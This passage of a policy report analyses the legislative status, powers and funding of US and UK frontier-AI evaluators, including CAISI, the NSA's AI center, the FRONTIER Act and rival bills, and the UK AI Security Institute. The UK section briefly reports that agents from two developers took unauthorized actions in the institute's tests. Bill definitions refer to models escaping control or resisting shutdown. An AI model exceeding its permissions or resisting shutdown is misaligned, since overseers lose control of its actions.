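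On the day the draft was released, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze on state laws, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill on frontier models had died after the White House opposed it.

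Much of the dispute was about how many laws the clause would cover. Everyone agreed that it covered the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock writes that most AI safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if the clause had covered only those laws, because a stronger federal version would have replaced each state rule.

But the draft defined development to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Many state laws seem to regulate use, but companies can comply with them only during development. For example, if a state forbade chatbots from having certain conversations with children, a company might have to retrain its model to comply. A court could decide that such a law regulates development in practice, even if it is written as a rule about use. The Supreme Court reasoned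 this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris* when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, and federal law already did that. The draft therefore worried child-safety groups that had no particular interest in frontier models.

Bullock's larger objection is to preempting laws that states have not yet written. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. If preemption stopped states from passing more until 2029 and Congress then failed to act again, the rules in place in 2026 would have to govern much more capable models. He concludes that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would still do more harm than good as written.

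The industry's case for preemption is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a more modest argument that the group's president, Matt Schruers, made at a debate in December. He said conflicting rules cost small firms the most, and some of them may leave states where compliance is too hard.

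Preempting state law has little to do with testing models, since CAISI can run an evaluation whatever California requires of the developer. The draft combined the center with preemption because each sponsor needed something to offer the other, so people who wanted the center but not preemption had to oppose the whole bill.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

The House science committee voted unanimously on June 25, three weeks after the draft came out, for a bill that included the center but not preemption, Roll Call reported. The vote is good evidence that people's objections to the larger draft were not about the center, though the comparison is imperfect because the committee's bill also provided much less money for the center.

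The bill would rename the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name would drop "standards", the work Kratsios wanted the center to concentrate on.

The committee kept its agreement partly by postponing a decision on how much funding to authorize. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, whereas the June draft would have authorized $300 million over three years. The chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte, who withdrew his amendment for $100 million, expected the right amount to be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor.

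He also dropped a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring "critical technical experts". The cap received less attention than the funding but could be harder to change, because appropriators reconsider the budget every year, while a cap in the center's own statute would normally stay until Congress amended the act. Even if a later Congress offered the center $100 million, the cap could prevent it from hiring enough of the experts it needed.

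Staff are likely to be the main expense. Analyzing a proposal by OpenAI, Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that computing power would not be the main constraint even with a budget of $100 million a year, because testing a finished model takes far less than training one. The scarcer resources are experts whom the companies also want to hire and secure facilities for classified work. A single classified computing environment could take up a large share of a $20 million budget.

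### Eleven bills and no floor vote

The sponsors split the 269-page June draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bills assigned to the science committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

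Splitting the draft let the popular parts advance but did not settle the disagreement over preemption. Preemption and the safety rules moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which the parts of the original draft could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

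Under that plan, the center's bill had to wait for the most disputed part of the package. The House often passes uncontroversial bills quickly under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, and a bill with unanimous committee support would have been a good candidate. But if a sponsor lets the popular bill pass alone, colleagues have less reason to accept the disputed one.

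On September 16, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor and that Congress needed "to get Jay's legislation done".

### The FRONTIER Act

The new bill moved the regulatory work from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the auditors and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). CAISI could then remain a testing office under its own bill, which would reduce the risk that companies stop sharing models with it. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and could presumably remove that person as easily as officials removed Collin Burns from CAISI.

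Obligations would increase with a company's size. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to let a licensed auditor assess their precautions continuously. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors, and no developer could hire a licensed auditor until those rules existed.

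The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, which would exempt more companies, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not let the regulator cover those that fall below the thresholds.

The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by the model or its escape from human control. An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making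 a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Penalties for violations would reach up to $10 million a day.

These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause responds to the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without a hearing. But it might not prevent a repeat, because an official could cite a different ground, such as foreign espionage.

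The sponsors also narrowed preemption after complaints about the June draft (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. These terms were close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called reasonable, though they would still stop states from going further than Congress.

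### Rival hosts

Other members have proposed different evaluators, and each choice of host comes with a different idea of what the evaluator is for.

Cantwell would keep the work near NIST but make more of it compulsory. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan from October in which NIST writes the safety standards, and government and independent experts test models continuously. Auditors would confirm that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act in which NIST would lead model testing and verification. NIST would bring experience in measurement, but under either plan companies could no longer simply ignore its findings.

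Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) are drafting a different SAFE AI Act in the House. Their outline, published on November 19, includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, goes furthest toward licensing because it would require approval for every release.

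Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would have the Commerce Department write the regulations and the National Security Agency (NSA) review the models, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to submit each covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

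The NSA's clearances and hacking expertise suit the task. But the agency breaks into foreign computer systems, so a developer may wonder whether it would report every flaw it found in a model or keep some for its own use. The NSA would also need help from other agencies to review biological risks.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put a mandatory evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's largest computers, and its scientists are used to secret work. But CAISI's staff and its agreements with developers are in the Department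 of Commerce, so the program would have to build its own relationships with developers or rely on CAISI's.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The law firm also describes a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to promote, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

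The bills also differ in what happens when the evaluator is slow.

| Bill | Main federal body | Power over a release | If that body is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI at NIST | None | Nothing changes |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI in Commerce | Audits, fines and court orders | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Under secretary in Commerce | Secretary can suspend a model | Release goes ahead, and orders expire |
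| American AI Security Act | NSA | Developer must generally follow recommendations | Developer may release after the deadline |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Testing before release | Release waits, if the law requires a finished test |
| Sanders and Casar | New agency | Ban and pause | Pause continues |

### What a deadline does to a review

Khan makes the main argument against a review that ends automatically. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but that developers could proceed if the center missed a deadline. Khan objects that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It would work while the center had enough staff and fail when the center was busiest. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has the same weakness, although the NSA's recommendations would carry more weight than CAISI's would under OpenAI's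 proposal, which would not let the center block a release.

Suppose the NSA assigns 40 testers to this work and a full review occupies ten of them for 30 days. They can finish four reviews in the first month, and four more if the agency extends the rest. If developers submit ten models in the same week, two can go on sale without a finished review. With only 20 testers, six can. Opponents of the law could therefore weaken it without amending it, by cutting the budget for testers, and developers could weaken it by submitting many versions at once.

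The argument does not apply to the duty to hand over a model, which does not depend on how many testers the NSA has. Even if it missed the deadline, the agency would have had the model and the developer's own safety results for up to 60 days, which is more than CAISI can demand now. It could also start with the models it considered most dangerous. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a well-funded agency might seldom miss a deadline that mattered. But when it did miss one, the NSA would lose the power to hold back a release, which is its most important power over a model that can help design a weapon.

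A bill could instead make every release wait until its review is finished. That would protect the public if the evaluator were understaffed, but it would let officials block a product by doing nothing. A company whose model sat untested for six months might have no decision to appeal. This is a serious concern when the administration has been in open dispute with one of the main developers.

Whether developers must wait for a late evaluation before releasing a model also affects who will lobby for the evaluator's budget. If they must wait, they lose money whenever the agency is short of staff, so they have a reason to ask Congress to fund it. An underfunded agency costs them nothing if they can release the model once the deadline passes. The Sanders and Casar bill would reverse the usual incentives even more sharply, because developers would want the new agency to open as soon as possible,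 while supporters of the bill's pause could prolong it by disagreeing about the agency's design.

Khan suggests a middle course in which a missed deadline leads to a further, time-limited extension. Gottheimer and Lawler allow one such extension. A stronger version could require the evaluator to state in writing what it had not yet tested and let a court end the delay if the reasons for it were poor. Anthropic, by contrast, proposes a system based on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

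The FRONTIER Act has no review before release, so it has no deadline of this kind, but its emergency orders raise a similar problem. If the secretary's staff could not complete a new finding within 90 days, the restriction would end even if the danger remained.

### The NSA's center is already in law

Unlike CAISI, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is named in statute. The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reported that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center at a public event. Congress put it into law in December 2024, in the intelligence section of the annual defense act.

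*FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the NSA's director to establish the center inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center within 90 days. The provision specifies the center's name, agency and unit, which is more than any version of the CAISI bill would do, but it is much less specific about the center's work. The center must develop guidance against attacks on AI systems and promote secure use of AI by the military's suppliers and operators of national security systems. It may also take on other functions the director considers appropriate, but evaluating frontier models is not among its listed duties.

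From December 2027, the director can also abolish the center without a vote of Congress, but must send the intelligence committees a report on the reasons six months in advance.

The statute still uses "Artificial Intelligence" in the name of the NSA's center, but the agency's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, now uses the president's preferred term, as his September order requires of websites. Putting CAISI's name in law might not keep that name in public use either.

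AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) records a June 2024 version of the bill that would have expanded the duties of the NSA's center. The center would have run a research testbed, arranged access to companies' models for qualified researchers and coordinated with NIST, but Congress dropped those provisions. A year later, Congress required the NSA's director to issue guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by other countries, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

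Senators are trying again with the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which would add a testbed at the NSA where outside researchers could test companies' models before release, if the companies agreed. The NSA would share what it learned so that developers could fix problems voluntarily. This would be the first statutory basis for pre-release testing at the NSA, but the bill would not require companies to submit models or authorize anyone to block a release.

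The bill also requires the director to use resources provided under a section of Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, more than a year before the committee reported the bill. If Congress enacts the clause unchanged, the center's statute will refer to a program that no longer has a legal basis.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote.

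Even with these large majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted together. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but that it would be hard to override a veto of a strong one.

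CAISI's own bill may avoid a veto. Republicans on the science committee voted for it unanimously, and Kratsios has told Congress that the center should be established in statute. Trump is more likely to veto a bill over other provisions, such as mandatory testing or weak preemption, than over the center itself.

The two parties are moving apart again on preemption. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. Broadband Breakfast calls this "floor preemption". The new version would also require disclosures and audits concerning AI systems that help build their successors, Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but a federal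 floor would leave companies with different rules in different states. In June, the center lost support over preemption, mainly among Democrats and state lawmakers. In the next Congress, a bill without preemption could lose the support of Republicans and the president.

Democrats also have to decide which committees will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee and then lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, whose position on the idea is unknown.

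These rivalries are partly about which department would host the evaluator, because a committee usually oversees the agencies in its field. The science committee approved the CAISI bill. The House sent the FRONTIER Act first to Energy and Commerce, and the American AI Security Act to Energy and Commerce and to the intelligence committee. A chairman who agreed to a host outside his committee's field could permanently lose oversight of the evaluator. Cantwell may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Warner may lead the Senate intelligence committee. Both have proposed giving NIST a central role, which could make agreement easier in the Senate than in the House.

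The surest way around these obstacles is to use a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI through such a bill, since a president who vetoed it would risk a government shutdown or a lapse in defense policy. But the annual defense act authorizes funding without providing it, so CAISI would still need a separate appropriation.

Congress has used the defense act this way before, to pass the provision on the NSA's center. This year's bill was unfinished at the start of December, and members were competing to attach other AI measures to it. The strongest push was for limits on chip exports to China, which both Johnson and Jeffries supported after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. If lawmakers do not include CAISI in that bill or another one before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce their bills and start again in committee.

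## The UK AI Security Institute and its promised statutory footing

In July 2024 the British government promised to write its national evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), into law. It has yet to introduce a bill, although with its large majority in the House of Commons it could have passed one without the bargaining that has held up Congress. AISI has still become the best-funded public evaluator in the world. But in July 2026 a new prime minister moved it to another department by announcement, and in September it lost access to some of the newest American models because of a request from the White House.

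### A promise in two parts

The institute began as part of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that also looked for uses of AI in public services. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the taskforce's research and testing moved to the new institute in November 2023, while its other work stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute was also part of DSIT.

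The institute also took a narrow view of that job, telling Parliament that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Members of Parliament (MPs) were more concerned about whether it could get access to the models at all. Developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to let it test models before release, but by May 2024 the Commons science committee was worried by reports that some had not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

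Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the commitment on July 17. Nine days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the legislation would put the institute "on a statutory footing, providing it with a permanent remit" (Kyle (2024), in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*). He said a consultation would follow "shortly".

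By November, Tech Monitor reported, the plan was for the bill to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. Kyle said in December that testing conditions would be no stricter than those developers had already accepted (Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*).

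The two parts would have solved different problems. Arm's-length status would have made it harder for a minister to redirect the institute, but a developer could still have refused to share a model. Binding agreements would have dealt with refusals. The government did not always distinguish between the two. Its reply to the science committee presented the statutory footing as a way to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

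### Two years of delay

On February 14, 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change to the chair of the science committee (Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*). The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle had set up a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

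If Parliament had passed an act in 2024, it could have written the institute's old name into law, but it probably would not have preserved the old focus. A remit "to enhance the safety of AI" is broad enough to cover all the new work and does not require any work on bias.

No bill appeared in 2025. In April, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government was retreating on legislation. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, said it was "most certainly not going backwards" and pointed to the institute's work (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)). He gave a similar answer in July. In November, another minister told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). By then ministers were also saying that existing regulators should supervise most AI in their own fields (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial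 Intelligence*), and they still held that view in June 2026.

LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames the delay on "competing priorities". The institute's success probably contributed, because ministers could answer questions about the missing law by describing the tests companies had agreed to voluntarily.

### A new department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

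Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganizations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The institute still shares a department with the officials who promote AI use, as it did in DSIT, but it is now closer to the prime minister. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that, in the institute's view, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he had the institute publish its briefing letter to him.

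A statute might not have prevented the move. British acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one, so that prime ministers can rearrange departments. An arm's-length institute would have reported to a new minister but kept its own board and staff contracts. Naming a department in the statute would have been riskier. The campaign group ControlAI proposed making the institute an independent regulator under DSIT, and a law that copied that wording would now refer to a department that no longer exists.

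### The money

The institute's £360 million in government backing is worth about $480 million. On a yearly basis, the US center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which implies that AISI spends roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year. (The report calls the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so CAISI seems to have changed its name again.)

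The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. Spread over two years, that would double the institute's budget. The same sum would last CAISI about 16 years at its present rate.

A statute would not guarantee that this funding continued, because a later chancellor could cut the budget of an arm's-length body almost as easily as that of a Cabinet Office unit. The money has paid for a staff of about 100, many of them from AI companies, who could leave faster than the government could replace them.

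### Washington's request

The United States restricted foreign access to frontier models twice in 2026. The first time, it used the law, imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety.

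The second restriction was informal. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. It had let American organizations test the model beforehand but, for the first time, had excluded AISI (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that no organization outside the United States had received the model. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This time the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

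A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in late August, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the American tests had already finished.

The institute lost more than a few weeks of testing time. Under the earlier arrangement, Anthropic had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with versions it never sold, early safeguards and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company changed its defenses in response to the researchers' findings. Testers who see a model only after its launch can still find the same faults, but customers are already using it by then.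 Mythos 5.1 was even harder to examine because only selected American organizations could use it.

Washington reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported the change on October 11, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test models before release. Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had already resumed on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and executives together. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

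Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy research group, is less hopeful. When the news about Mythos 5.1 broke, McBride wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset (TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

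### What a British law could have changed

An act that only established the institute would have made no difference in September, because the institute did not have the models. An act that made testing compulsory might have helped, since the White House had made a request, not an order. A developer with a legal duty in Britain would have had a good reason to decline the request or ask for a formal order. In June there was a formal order, so Anthropic would have faced conflicting duties in two countries. It would almost certainly have obeyed the country where it has its headquarters and most of its business.

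Parliament's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to the British market. It could ban the sale of untested models, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the company would have lost nothing from a ban. The threat would matter more for a model on general sale, though it might also delay the model's release in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, which regulates them more heavily. Rules on testing may explain only part of this modest difference. Google DeepMind is an exception because its headquarters are in London, so British law can reach its offices and staff directly.

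The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times. A statute could at least have required the government to tell Parliament when a developer refused access.

### Guardrails for Growth

Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up these problems in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarizes the report. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether a model meets it. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

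The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, and lists ten weaknesses for ministers to address.

| Weakness | Remedy in the committee's plan |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers decide, answering to Parliament |
| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of high-risk systems must give evaluators meaningful access |
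| No independent check on developers' safety claims | Regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | Regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No compulsory safety assessment before deployment | Developers must substantiate their claims, and again after material changes |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Reporting duty |
| No power to halt unsafe development or deployment | Regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend |
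| Weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall | Regulator can prohibit the release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels |

Putting AISI on a statutory footing, as Kyle promised, would not by itself fix any of the ten problems. Even binding agreements would mainly have dealt with the second. Most of the remedies depend on a new regulator, which the committee wants to keep separate from the institute. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

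### Should the tester also be the regulator?

One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies may volunteer less to a tester that can also punish them. The same concern applies to CAISI. No law required Anthropic to share as much as it did with AISI. Even with a legal right of access to a model, AISI could not easily make a company's engineers explain where they think the weak points are.

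Separation may also help with recruitment. According to The Indian Express, some people call a spell at the institute a "tour of duty". A researcher who would take a pay cut to break a model's safeguards might not take one to draft notices, hear objections and defend decisions in court, as a regulator must. A regulator that has approved a model also has a reason to play down faults it finds later. The institute has avoided this problem by refusing to declare any system safe.

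But the split would protect cooperation only if the institute's findings did not go straight to the regulator. Otherwise, developers would treat every test as the first step of an investigation, whichever body employed the testers. Withholding the findings, however, would force the regulator to repeat the tests or act without the results. Australia faces the same problem. Its government announced in November that a new AI safety regulator would enforce testing and reporting rules, alongside the existing institute. A parliamentary committee there recommends barring regulators from using certain information that companies must report as grounds for a penalty, though regulators could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)). Britain would need a similar rule, and the summary of the British committee's plan does not include one.

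Supporters of a stronger institute first point to its dependence on the companies. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* calls for a statutory footing and regulatory powers over the most advanced systems, and the LabourList article would make AISI the "regulator of choice" because it already has the expertise. This is a serious point because the UK has few such experts. A new regulator would need people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one, and the institute is the obvious place to find them.

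An evaluator that needs developers' permission to test their models also has a reason to avoid displeasing them. In August 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorized actions in its tests, and within weeks Anthropic released a model without showing it to the institute. De Zoete explained that nobody outside the United States had received the model, which makes retaliation unlikely. Still, the institute's managers must now consider the possibility of retaliation whenever they publish something a developer will dislike.

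*Safety first?*, published in 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argues more broadly that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that systems were safe. It recommends replacing voluntary access with new statutory powers, and testing AI more in the settings where people use it, together with the regulators of those sectors. A model that passes a laboratory test for weapons knowledge may still give dangerous advice in a hospital, where a medical regulator is better placed to notice. This argument supports new powers, but not necessarily giving them all to one body. When Narayan announced further safeguards in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

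Unlike Byrne's committee, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single statutory body for all uses of AI. Under its September proposal, the body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubt that one regulator could know enough about every sector. The public seems to favor independent regulation in some form. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 89% support for an independent regulator, though that figure does not settle who should do the testing.

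Parliament could instead give AISI a legal right to obtain models before release and leave fines and bans to the regulator. The institute would no longer depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, and they would have less to fear from it than from a body that could also punish them. They would probably still tell it less than they do now, at least at first.

### The bills already in Parliament

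Two bills before Parliament could affect the institute sooner, but neither would give it the statutory footing that Kyle promised. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. One of them, in UK Parliament's published amendment list, would name the institute in a clause on the duties of digital service providers. This would give AISI a place in law as a participant in cybersecurity regulation, not as an evaluator of frontier models.

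The government's own amendment, from October, is more powerful. Smith explains that if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, which would let the government inspect the developer and require it to test its models. Smith opposes the clause as too broad and too little debated. The clause would give these powers to the government, not to the institute, though ministers would presumably ask the institute for technical help.

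The second is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an individual MP without the government's backing. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI wrote the draft. The group has elsewhere proposed making AISI a regulator, but its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* never mentions the institute. The bill gives the powers to the home secretary, who could designate "a public authority" to use them.

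If the home secretary chose AISI, its inspectors could enter a developer's premises, demand access to any AI system and test it without the company watching. The company could not keep a record of the detailed results, which would stop developers from training their models to pass the test. But the bill's offenses cover only activity in the United Kingdom, so a company that developed a model wholly in California would not commit one.

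The fuller bill that Byrne's committee wants will have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which Mondaq does not expect to begin before late 2027. Burnham has put more effort into an international agreement. He has offered the institute's help to other countries and asked it to publish proposed standards for the G20. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's account of the November 30 hearing, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, promises to pass the Cyber Bill but does not mention a bill on frontier AI or a statutory footing for the institute.

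## The EU AI Office and South Korea's AI safety institute

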